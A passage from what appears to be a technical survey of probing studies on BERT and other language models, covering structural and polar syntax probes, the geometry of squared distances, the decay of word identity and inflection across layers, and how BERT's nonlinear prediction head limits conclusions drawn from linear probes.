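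The probe only narrowly recovered the correct tree. If the predicted distance between "dog" and "barked" had been 1.40, the verb would have attached to "outside", and only three of the four links would have been right. The usual score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of links that are right, so it would have been 75%. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the tree depends only on the order of the predicted distances, so a probe can predict distances that are far from the true ones and still recover every link. A separate score, the distance correlation, is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

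### Results on BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested each layer separately on sentences from the Penn Treebank. They report that suitable matrices exist for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. One baseline was ELMo's input layer, where vectors do not depend on context. Two others, Decay0 and Proj0, added context in simple ways without learning syntax. The baselines matter because a square $B$ for BERT-large has over a million parameters and could in principle do some parsing itself. They also matter because Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which work word by word, don't apply to trees.

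The probe works best in the middle of the network. Hewitt's examples for BERT-large come from layer 16 of 24, and a later probe, described below, peaked at the same layer. $B$ can have far fewer rows than columns, in which case it discards most directions in the hidden state. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the remaining directions the "syntactic subspace".

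### What is linear here

Multiplying by $B$ is a linear operation, but the squared length isn't. Written out, the prediction is

$$\hat{d}_{ij} = (h_i - h_j)^\top A\,(h_i - h_j), \qquad A = B^\top B$$

which is a weighted sum of *products* of coordinates. A probe restricted to weighted sums of the coordinates themselves could not do this job, however well BERT encoded the tree. Its prediction for a pair of words would be one number that depends on the first word plus another that depends on the second. The predictions for (the, dog) and (loudly, barked) would then have to add up to the same total as those for (the, barked) and (loudly, dog), since both totals contain the same four numbers. The true distances add up to 2 in one case and 4 in the other.

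The claim is that a linear map takes hidden states to a space where the distances between a sentence's words reflect their distances in its syntax tree. Tree distance is therefore not linearly decodable in the sense of the part-of-speech results. The method is still tightly restricted, because it uses the same map for all sentences and a fixed distance calculation after it.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, found a fully linear readout of syntax using BERT's attention weights instead of its hidden states. For each ordered pair of tokens, they collected the attention weights from all heads and layers of BERT-base, 144 numbers in total. A linear classifier on these numbers predicted whether two words had a direct link in the syntax tree with 85.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Another identified the type of link with 71.9% accuracy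 among 30 types, the most common of which made up 12% of the test examples. Attention weights are computed from dot products between queries and keys, so BERT has already done the kind of multiplication that the structural probe has to add.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones, and asked why. Coenen and colleagues showed that plain distances can work only for trees that form a single chain. In the example, "dog" has links to "the", "outside" and "barked", so each of these three words must be 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from the other two. "Dog" must therefore lie exactly halfway between "the" and "outside" on a straight line, and also exactly halfway between "the" and "barked". But that puts "outside" and "barked" at the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

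With squared distances, every tree fits, and the construction is short. Put the root at the origin. Place each other word one unit away from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all the directions used so far:

$$f(\text{root}) = 0, \qquad f(t_i) = f(\text{head of } t_i) + e_i$$

For the example, this gives "barked" (0, 0, 0, 0), "dog" (1, 0, 0, 0), "loudly" (0, 1, 0, 0), "the" (1, 0, 1, 0) and "outside" (1, 0, 0, 1). The path from "the" to "loudly" has three links, which are perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance is 3 by Pythagoras's theorem. A tree of $n$ words needs $n - 1$ dimensions. Coenen and colleagues also prove that for any power below 2, some tree can't be embedded. Every tree can be embedded with a power above 2, but they know of no simple description of the resulting geometry.

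In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a network could place each word by adding a random step of about unit length to its head's position. Each word would then need information only about its own head, not about which directions are already taken. With 1,024 dimensions, a pair of words four links apart would get a squared distance of 4, give or take 0.18. The paper prints a different formula for this spread, but its derivation gives $m\sqrt{2/d}$ for $m$ links in $d$ dimensions.

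This explains why squared distance is a natural way to encode trees, but it doesn't show that BERT constructs the encoding this way. BERT's squared distances also match tree distances only approximately. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas an exact match would give 1 for every link. Prepositions were unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. Coenen and colleagues suspect that these differences are systematic and that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks.

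### A nonlinear probe with the same number of parameters

If BERT stored trees in some curved form, a linear map would miss part of them. Replacing $B$ with a neural network would be a poor test, because the network would have many more parameters. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept $B$ and changed the distance. Their most successful version uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, with a constant $\sigma$ that sets the scale:

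$$d_{\text{RBF}}^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They tested it on the final layer of multilingual BERT.

| Language | UUAS, linear (%) | UUAS, RBF (%) | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
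| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The improvement in UUAS is statistically significant in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information nonlinearly. They point out that attention weights also involve the exponential of a dot product, so they resemble an RBF kernel if the vectors all have the same length.

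The formula doesn't support that conclusion. The RBF distance always rises with the linear distance, so for a given $B$ the two rank all pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe with the same $B$ would recover every tree that the RBF probe recovers. The gain must come from training, which produced a better $B$.

A likely reason, which White and colleagues give, is that the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on the nearby words that determine the links. This would also explain why the distance correlation, which counts all pairs equally, got worse in three of the languages. The RBF probe also had the help of regularization, a penalty that restrains the matrix. The experiment does show that the original loss is not the best way to find $B$, and that a linear probe's UUAS can understate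 how much of the tree a linear map can recover.

### Trees made of nonsense words

A probe could do well without much syntax, because linking words with related meanings, such as "dogs" and "bark", will often give the right answer. To separate syntax from meaning, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, 2021) took test sentences from the English Web Treebank and replaced many of the words with invented ones that look like English, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Each invented word had the same part of speech and ending as the word it replaced, so the correct tree stayed the same. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both kinds.

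On normal sentences, the structural probe's distance correlation for the large version of BERT was 0.078 above a simple baseline. On nonsense sentences, this margin shrank by 53%, to 0.037. For RoBERTa, another masked language model, it fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation on nonsense sentences dropped to 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next one.

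The baseline ignores the words and outputs, for each sentence length, a tree made from the most frequent links in the training data. A lead of 0.078 over this baseline is modest, even on normal text.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also used a "perceptron probe", which learns the same kind of matrix but is trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree. On nonsense sentences, its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of the best comparable baseline, which used word vectors without context plus position information. So BERT keeps much of its advantage when the words are meaningless, at least when the probe is trained to predict links rather than distances.

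The drop could have several causes. The probes were not trained on nonsense words, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the probes, rather than BERT, may be responsible. They would have preferred to train on nonsense sentences too, but didn't have enough invented words. Another possible cause is that BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, and the experiment used only the first fragment's hidden state, which may not encode the ending that marks a word as a plural or a verb.

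### Adding direction and type

A five-word sentence has 125 possible undirected trees. Once each link has a direction and one of 36 labels, such as "subject" or "object", there are over a billion. The structural probe can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because the squared distance between two words is the same in both directions. Hewitt and Manning used a second matrix to predict each word's depth below the root, which gives the directions but not the labels.

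Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, read all of this from one matrix. Their "polar probe" takes the existence of a link from the distance between two words, as before, and its type from the direction of the difference vector $s = B(h_i - h_j)$. The loss has an extra term over pairs of links, with $\lambda = 10$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\Big(\cos(s, s') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\Big)^2$$

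The extra term pushes the vectors for links of the same type to point the same way and the vectors for links of different types to be perpendicular. To label a new link, the probe compares the link's vector with the average vector for each type and picks the closest match. The sign of the match shows which word is the head.

They tested BERT-large and two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. All three did best at layer 16. BERT-large scored highest, with the correct words, direction and label for 70.2% of links, against 62.9% for Llama and 60.6% for Mistral. BERT-large is about twenty times smaller than the others, but its hidden state at "dog" can include information from a verb that comes later. On a language model with random weights, the probe classified link types no better than chance. Most of the detailed analysis, including the finding that about 128 dimensions are enough,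 covers Llama.

The two parts of the loss can't both reach their ideal values. In "the dog chased a cat", both articles have the same relation to their nouns. If the steps from "dog" to "the" and from "cat" to "a" are identical, they cancel out when we subtract one article's position from the other's. The squared distance between the articles is then 2, although they are four links apart. The tree can still be recovered in this case, because linked words are still the closest. This fits the result on Llama, where the polar probe and the structural probe recovered undirected trees equally well.

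*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, looked for systematic errors using 80,000 generated sentences and the same three models. Both probes are biased towards links between nearby words. In a left-to-right model, a distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single phrase such as "to the cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are big" often led the polar probe to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as "keys". This error was less common with BERT-large. Hewitt's blog post had shown subject and verb staying close in BERT-large despite several intervening nouns, but only in four example sentences.

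A word's predictability had little effect on accuracy. This is consistent with the nonsense-word test, because even an unexpected English word has a meaning and a familiar vector, which an invented word lacks. Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for the errors: links between adjacent words dominate the training corpus, the models may encode syntax in a curved form that a linear map distorts, or the models may get the syntax wrong themselves. They propose training the probes next on sentences with longer and deeper links, which would test the first explanation.

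## Word identity and inflection from layer to layer

A probe that recognizes a word can often look up its part of speech, so it matters how clearly the hidden state at each layer identifies the word. The same question applies to the word's *inflection*, its grammatical form, such as past tense in "walked" or plural in "dogs".

Researchers have tracked word identity across layers by clustering hidden states, studying the geometry of whole categories, and training probes. With all three methods, they found that the identity of a visible word fades over at least the first part of the network. Only the probing studies tested inflection, and they found that it stays easy to decode. The results conflict on whether word identity returns near the top of the network.

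### Clusters of hidden states

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same Transformer on three tasks: masked language modelling, left-to-right language modelling, and translation from English. For translation, they studied the encoder, which reads the English sentence. The English text, architecture and initial parameters were the same each time, so differences between the hidden states should come from the task.

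They wanted the mutual information between a token and its hidden state, which nobody can compute directly for vectors of 512 numbers. Their solution was to replace each vector with a cluster number. For each layer, they collected hidden states from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The k-means algorithm then sorted these into 10,000 clusters, so that vectors close to each other usually shared a cluster. With $T$ for the token and $C$ for the cluster, the estimate needs only counts:

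$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, "dog" and "cat", equally common, and two clusters. If each token has its own cluster, the cluster number identifies the token and the mutual information estimate is 1 bit. If a quarter of each token's occurrences fall into the other token's cluster, the estimate drops to 0.19 bits. If one cluster contains subjects and the other contains objects, with "dog" and "cat" equally common in both, the estimate is zero.

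In the left-to-right model, the estimate fell from layer to layer. A word's own identity is only partly useful for predicting the next word, so the model does not need to keep all of it. The estimate fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the first stage context encoding and the second token reconstruction.

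These curves estimate how much word identity determines which hidden states are close together. They can't be the exact mutual information, which by Pimentel and colleagues' argument would be the same at every layer. In the example with subjects and objects, the estimate is zero even if some small coordinate of the hidden state still distinguishes "dog" from "cat" perfectly. A fall in the estimate therefore means that context affects the distances more, and the word may still be recoverable. Voita and colleagues also warn that mutual information is difficult to estimate from finite samples.

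The curve falls and then recovers because the top layers predict a word from context, and in ordinary text that word is usually the same as the input word. Voita and colleagues tested this against the possibility that the top layers bring back the input word itself. They looked at positions where a random word had replaced the original, as in "my dog is apple". At these positions, information about the input word ("apple") fell with depth, while information about the word to be predicted ("hairy") rose.

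As a further check, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the strongest linear correlation between two sets of vectors. A perfect score means that one set is a linear transformation of the other. In the translation encoder, the change from one layer to the next shrank steadily towards the top. The masked and left-to-right models showed no steady decline, which fits the idea that they have a separate prediction stage. This check doesn't depend on clusters, but it doesn't measure word identity specifically.

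The main finding held for different amounts of training data, different random initializations, and English text from two translation corpora, but none of these models was BERT.

### Separability without a trained probe

Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) studied BERT in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, using a measure called *manifold capacity*. A manifold here is the cloud of hidden states that share a label, such as all occurrences of "dog" or all plural nouns. Capacity measures how many such clouds a hyperplane can separate per dimension.

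Take $P$ categories and give each one a plus or a minus at random, with every hidden state in a category getting the same sign. Then check whether any hyperplane separates the pluses from the minuses. Repeat this for many random assignments while varying the number of dimensions, until about half of the assignments are separable. If this happens at $N_c$ dimensions, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_c}$$

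For example, if 33 parts of speech reach the halfway point at 300 dimensions, the capacity is 0.11. A layer with higher capacity keeps the categories separable in fewer dimensions.

Counting dimensions addresses the problem that a small enough sample is separable under any labels, even ones assigned by coin flip. A result by Thomas Cover (1965) implies that, for unrelated points, half of all possible labelings are linearly separable when there are two points per dimension. Mamou and colleagues sampled 50 hidden states per category. If those 50 were no closer to each other than to the rest, the capacity would be 2/50, or 0.04, and 33 parts of speech would need 825 dimensions. If the 50 states in each category were identical, the capacity could rise to 2. Capacity above the lower limit of 0.04 is therefore a sign that the category has some structure. Networks with random weights mostly stay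 near that limit.

Mamou and colleagues mostly used a formula from statistical physics that predicts capacity from the shape of the clouds, and report that it agrees with the direct search. Capacity is higher when the clouds are small, when they extend in few directions, and when their centres are uncorrelated.

Computing capacity doesn't require splitting the data into training and test sets, which removes one source of arbitrary choices. But capacity describes a given sample, so it measures linear separability, not linear decodability. A part-of-speech probe has to tell nouns from everything else, whereas capacity depends on every possible grouping of the categories, including arbitrary ones such as nouns and adverbs against verbs and determiners.

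### Opposite trends at masked and visible positions

Mamou and colleagues computed capacity in BERT-base for 80 frequent words, 33 parts of speech, 61 semantic tags, named entities (people, organizations and so on) and depth in the syntax tree. They did this once with the words masked and once with them visible.

At masked positions, capacity increased through the layers for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and named entities. The clouds got smaller, occupied fewer directions and became less correlated. We would expect this if BERT gradually narrows down the missing word. Relative to the first layer, capacity increased about as much for parts of speech as for words, although the training task only rewards predicting the word. Capacity for tree depth generally fell, perhaps because tree depth is a number and the measure is based on separate categories.

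At visible tokens, the trend reversed. Word capacity was highest at the input and then dropped steeply, while capacity for parts of speech fell more gently. Word capacity was still much higher than at masked positions.

The fall for parts of speech appears to contradict the probes of Liu and colleagues, which became more accurate over the first half of BERT. Mamou and colleagues investigated the conflict with linear support vector machines, classifiers that place the hyperplane with the widest possible margin. When they trained on 80% of the data, as Liu and colleagues had, the share of examples recognized rose with depth. When they trained on 10%, it *fell*. (Both figures cover only examples that belong to the part of speech in question, so they leave out false alarms.)

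The ranking of BERT's layers can depend on the size of the classifier's training set. Deeper layers can allow a better rule for identifying parts of speech, but the classifier needs many examples to find it. Description length also reflects how hard the rule is to learn, so it might rank the layers differently from accuracy.

Mamou and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. In the first layer, the representations of "love" as a noun and as a verb are very close together and far from those of other words. In later layers, the two uses separate, while the representations of "love" as a whole spread out and overlap with those of neighbouring words. Separating the uses of a word helps a well-trained probe, but the overlap with other words lowers the capacity.

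If that is right, capacity should behave differently for ambiguous words. When the analysis was repeated with words that occur as at least three different parts of speech, part-of-speech capacity this time rose with depth, most strongly in the middle layers. Determiners and other categories with few members were well separated at the input, because a handful of words make up each category, but became more tangled with depth. Categories with many members, such as nouns, changed little.

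The decline at visible tokens isn't inherent to the architecture. After Mamou and colleagues trained BERT further to label parts of speech, capacity for that task rose with depth at visible tokens but barely changed at masked positions, which the extra training didn't include.

### Probes for lemma and inflection

The most direct evidence about inflection comes from *Model Internal Sleuthing*, in which Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models to predict a word's inflection and its *lemma*, or dictionary form. "Walk", "walks" and "walked" share the lemma "walk", while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection.

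The English data consist of 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives from the GUM corpus, a hand-labelled collection of texts from many genres. They cover 7,848 lemmas but only eight inflections. Singular nouns are the most common (36.2%), and comparatives (0.7%) and superlatives (0.5%) are the rarest. The sentences average 6.5 words, and none of the words are masked. If a model splits a word into fragments, the probe uses the representation of the last one.

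The linear probe is a ridge regression, which has an exact solution. With one row of $X$ per hidden state, and one column of $Y$ per class containing a 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the weights are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The small penalty $\lambda = 0.01$ discourages large weights, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 64 units. The accuracies below are percentages on held-out words, with 0% depth at the start of the network and 100% at the last layer.

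| Model and concept | Probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inflection | Linear | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| | MLP | 94.1 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| BERT-base, lemma | Linear | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| | MLP | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| BERT-large, inflection | Linear | 93.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| | MLP | 94.3 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
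| BERT-large, lemma | Linear | 89.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| | MLP | 92.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 67.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3, inflection | Linear | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| | MLP | 94.4 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3, lemma | Linear | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| | MLP | 92.0 | 88.5 | 78.1 | 57.4 | 31.8 |

Accuracy on inflection stays above 93% throughout. Inflection is easy to decode from the start, since endings such as "-ed" usually reveal it, and in BERT-base the linear probe's error falls from 6.6% to 2.3% by the middle of the network. Lemma accuracy falls at every step, and by the last layer of BERT-base the linear probe gets only half of the lemmas right. In the left-to-right models, accuracy on inflection is also high and fairly flat, and lemma accuracy falls overall, though in some of them it partly recovers along the way. Li and Subramani also tested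 five other languages, but not with BERT or DeBERTa.

The probes identify inflection well on average but do worse on some rare forms. Averaged over BERT-base's layers, the linear probe recognized 76% of superlatives and the MLP 94%, although the test set contained only 52 superlatives.

The controls give another view of word identity. Li and Subramani also reported selectivity, using random labels as Hewitt and Liang did. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy recovers the random-label scores, here for BERT-base in per cent:

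| Random labels in place of | Probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Linear | 58.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| | MLP | 80.2 | 67.1 | 56.7 | 47.0 | 42.4 |
| Lemma | Linear | 76.4 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| | MLP | 88.1 | 83.1 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 56.1 |

The values in every row fall with depth. Memorizing words gets harder while inflection accuracy stays high, so the probes must depend less on memorized words in the later layers. This is good evidence that inflection is linearly decodable independently of word identity.

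For lemmas, selectivity is low at every depth (9 to 13 points for the linear probe on BERT-base), and Li and Subramani conclude that the probes mostly memorize. They add that this may be unsurprising with thousands of classes, many of them rare. It is close to inevitable, because the data contain only about 1.5 word forms per lemma (11,720 forms for 7,848 lemmas). A probe therefore learns lemmas mostly by memorizing a label for each word, as it must with random labels, so the low selectivity reflects the task rather than BERT.

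### What the gap between the probes shows

At 75% depth in BERT-base, the MLP beats the linear probe by 15.5 points on lemmas but only 0.9 points on inflection. An early version of the study cited such gaps as evidence that BERT stores lemmas in an increasingly nonlinear form. That conclusion holds only if the MLP can do everything the linear probe can and more.

For inflection, it can. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so two units can reproduce any weighted sum $z$:

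$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$$

A linear readout of eight inflections uses eight weighted sums, which an MLP can reproduce with 16 hidden units. This MLP has 64, and its extra flexibility improves on the linear readout by less than a point.

For lemmas, the MLP can't imitate the linear probe. On BERT-base, it passes 768 numbers through 64 hidden units, and copying an arbitrary linear probe this way could take 1,536 units. With one class per lemma, the supposedly more powerful MLP has about 550,000 weights, while the linear probe has about 6 million. On Pythia-6.9B, a left-to-right model, the MLP scores 68.3% at 75% depth, against 82.9% for the linear probe. At the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, it scores only 7.5%, against 53.0%, which looks like a failure of training.

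In BERT, the smaller probe wins, so the number of weights can't explain the gap. But the loss functions also differ. The MLP minimizes cross-entropy, while ridge regression minimizes squared error, which can miss classes that a linear probe could separate. Suppose the hidden states of three equally common lemmas lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. With a negligible penalty, the regression gives them the scores

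$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{x}{2}$$

All three lemmas tie at 0, and one of the outer lemmas scores highest everywhere else, so the middle lemma never scores highest on its own. The scores $-2x - 1$, $0$ and $2x - 1$ are also linear, and they classify all three lemmas correctly. Classes can be missed in this way when they outnumber the dimensions, as the lemmas do in BERT, but this is much less of a risk with eight inflections.

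The lemma gap may therefore arise because the model stores lemmas nonlinearly, because the regression is a weak probe, or both. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy would help distinguish these explanations, ideally alongside an MLP wide enough to approximate the linear probe.

The current version of the study defines the gap as a difference in selectivity, which changes the result. For English, the gap is mostly zero or negative. At 75% depth in BERT-base, the MLP gains 15.5 points over the linear probe on real lemmas but 18.5 points on random labels, so the gap is −3. Li and Subramani infer that the MLP's extra accuracy often comes from memorization. This is a fair reason to prefer the linear probe for inflection. It is less convincing for lemmas, because recognizing the word is most of the task, and the MLP does recognize words better in BERT's later layers. The figures do support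 the conclusion that a visible word's identity becomes harder for both probes to extract with depth.

### Whether the word comes back

The probes on BERT do not show the recovery that Voita and colleagues found. Lemma accuracy is lower at the last layer than at 75% depth in both sizes of BERT, and in BERT-base the random-label scores keep falling too. Mamou and colleagues also describe only a decline in word capacity at visible tokens.

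In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token in large language models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the early layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before dropping again near the end.

The training task probably matters, as Voita and colleagues argued. DeBERTa-v3, which loses lemmas most severely and ends at 30.9%, is not strictly a masked language model. Its main training task was to detect which tokens another model had replaced, so its last layer never had to predict words. The lack of recovery in BERT is more puzzling because its last layer was trained to predict words.

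One possible reason is that Voita and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which a model can predict more easily than the thousands of mostly rare lemmas in the GUM corpus. Their estimate also rises whenever hidden states for the same token move closer together, whether or not a ridge regression can use this. Running their estimator on BERT would show whether the model or the method is responsible. Another possibility is that BERT has not finished predicting the word at its last layer, since the hidden state still has to pass through the prediction head.

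## BERT's nonlinear prediction head and claims of linear separability

Unlike GPT-2's prediction head, BERT's has a dense layer (a learned matrix and bias) followed by a GELU, so BERT can still apply a nonlinear function after its last transformer layer. This matters because the main theoretical arguments for expecting linear representations assume that a model turns its final vector into word scores with a linear map.

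### The hyperplane that a linear head guarantees

Suppose a head receives a vector $z$ and computes each token's *logit*, its score before the softmax, as

$$\ell_t = u_t \cdot z + c_t$$

where $u_t$ is the token's vector in the unembedding and $c_t$ is its bias. The softmax divides $\exp(\ell_t)$ by a sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for "is" and "are", so it cancels when we compare them:

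$$\log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} = (u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}) \cdot z + (c_{\text{is}} - c_{\text{are}})$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $z$ plus a constant, so it equals zero on a hyperplane. The model assigns "is" a higher probability than "are" on one side of the hyperplane and a lower one on the other. For example, if "is" has the vector (2, 0) and bias 0, and "are" has the vector (0, 1) and bias 0.5, the log-odds are $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$. At $z = (1, 1)$ they equal 0.5, which makes "is" about 1.65 times as probable as "are".

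This is true of every pair of tokens, regardless of how the model was trained or how badly it predicts. The token "is" ranks first only where it scores higher than every other token, which means that $z$ lies on the correct side of about 30,000 hyperplanes at once. The region where this holds is convex, so if "is" ranks first at two points, it also ranks first everywhere on the line segment between them.

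The hyperplane separates inputs by which token the model scores higher, and that token may be wrong. If a model scores "is" above "are" after "the dogs near the tree", that input falls on the "is" side, although the subject is plural. Each pair of tokens also has its own hyperplane. Nothing so far shows that the hyperplane for "was" and "were" is parallel to the one for "is" and "are", so we don't yet have a single direction for grammatical number.

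### Where the guarantee applies in BERT

The guarantee applies to whatever vector the unembedding multiplies. In Kobayashi and colleagues' equations for the GPT-2 and BERT heads, that vector appears at a different point in each head.

| | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the last hidden state and the unembedding | Layer normalization | Dense layer, GELU, layer normalization |
| Learned biases in the head | One vector, in the normalization | One vector in the dense layer, one in the normalization, and one number per token |
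| Vector in which log-odds are linear | The normalized last hidden state | The output of the head's own normalization |
| Nonlinear steps between the last hidden state and that vector | Normalization | GELU and normalization |

In BERT, then, we get a hyperplane only after the GELU and the normalization. The extra layer is a design choice that training on masked words doesn't require. A masked language model with GPT-2's head would have the same guarantee as GPT-2, so it makes sense to check the head before making a claim about any other masked model.

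Normalization is a smaller obstacle than the GELU, but it still matters. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that layer normalization maps a fixed direction to another fixed direction, unless the original direction is the one that normalization removes by subtracting the average. But normalization also divides the amount of a feature along that direction by the spread of the whole vector. An amount of 2 stays at 2 when the spread is 1 but becomes 0.5 when the spread is 4, so a single threshold may no longer work for all hidden states.

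### A head that separates inseparable hidden states

A small example shows how much the GELU can change. Its invented hidden states are the four points from earlier that no line could separate, each with a third coordinate of zero added. The model should score "is" above "are" for two of them and below "are" for the other two. The dense layer outputs $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and a constant 0.5 from its bias. The normalization has a scale of 1 and a bias of 0.

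| Last hidden state | Verb | After the dense layer | After GELU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | is | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.35) | (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) |
| (1, 1, 0) | is | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.35) | (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) |
| (1, 0, 0) | are | (1, −1, 0.5) | (0.84, −0.16, 0.35) | (1.22, −1.23, 0.01) |
| (0, 1, 0) | are | (−1, 1, 0.5) | (−0.16, 0.84, 0.35) | (−1.23, 1.22, 0.01) |

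No plane separates the classes in the first column. For any weights $w$ and constant $b$, the scores of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the scores of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The scores in one pair therefore can't both be positive while those in the other are both negative.

In the last column, the third coordinate alone is enough to separate the two classes. If the vectors for "is" and "are" differ by (0, 0, 1) and their biases by −0.7, the log-odds are 0.71 for the first class and −0.69 for the second. The head gives the right verb about twice the probability of the wrong one in all four cases.

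The dense layer computes the same difference twice, with opposite signs. The two GELU outputs add up to zero only when the difference is zero, so their sum indicates whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, regardless of which is larger. The normalization then compares these outputs with the constant. In the "are" states, the third coordinate is almost exactly the average of the three, so it ends up near zero.

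With a linear head, the set of states where "are" scores higher than "is" would be convex, but with this head it isn't. The point (0.5, 0.5, 0) lies halfway between the two "are" states, yet the head scores "is" higher there.

A linear probe on these hidden states could do no better than assign 50% to each verb, and we might conclude that the last layer contains no information about the choice. The head makes the choice correctly every time. (The same gap limits linear erasure, the removal of everything that a linear probe could recover, because a nonlinear reader may still recover the concept.)

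This example shows only that such a head is possible, not whether BERT's training ever produces an arrangement like this one. BERT-base's head has 768 GELU units for its whole vocabulary, so it can't separate arbitrary arrangements for every pair of words.

### Concepts that the head discards

Conversely, a linear probe can read information that the same head does not use. A probe can tell the states (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) apart by checking whether $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1, but they produce identical outputs from the dense layer onwards because that layer uses only the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The layer does not use $x_3$ either, so if $x_3$ recorded whether the sentence was a question, a probe could read this with perfect accuracy, but it would have no effect on the predicted word.

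Even when the dense layer preserves a concept, the GELU may nearly erase it. Suppose one of the dense layer's outputs is −4 for singular subjects and −6 for plural ones. A probe on the last hidden state can use this gap of 2. The GELU maps the two values to about −0.0001 and 0, leaving almost no gap.

This makes it hard to draw conclusions from probes of the last hidden state. The head can use a concept that no linear probe can decode, or ignore one that every linear probe can decode. After the last layer, only the head processes the hidden state at a masked position, so information it discards cannot affect the predicted word. The same information in layer 6 could still affect the prediction, because later layers may convert it to a form the head uses.

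### Word frequency comes partly from the head

The head also adds its own information. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by deleting its biases one at a time. They ran 5,000 text sequences through BERT with some tokens masked, averaged the predicted probabilities over all predictions, and compared each word's average with its frequency in BERT's training text.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

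$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

To give a sense of scale, a 50–50 split between two words has a divergence of 0.22 from an 80–20 split, using natural logarithms. Kobayashi and colleagues obtained these values:

| Model | All biases | Without the normalization bias | Without the dense layer's bias | Without the per-token bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
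| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 | – | – |

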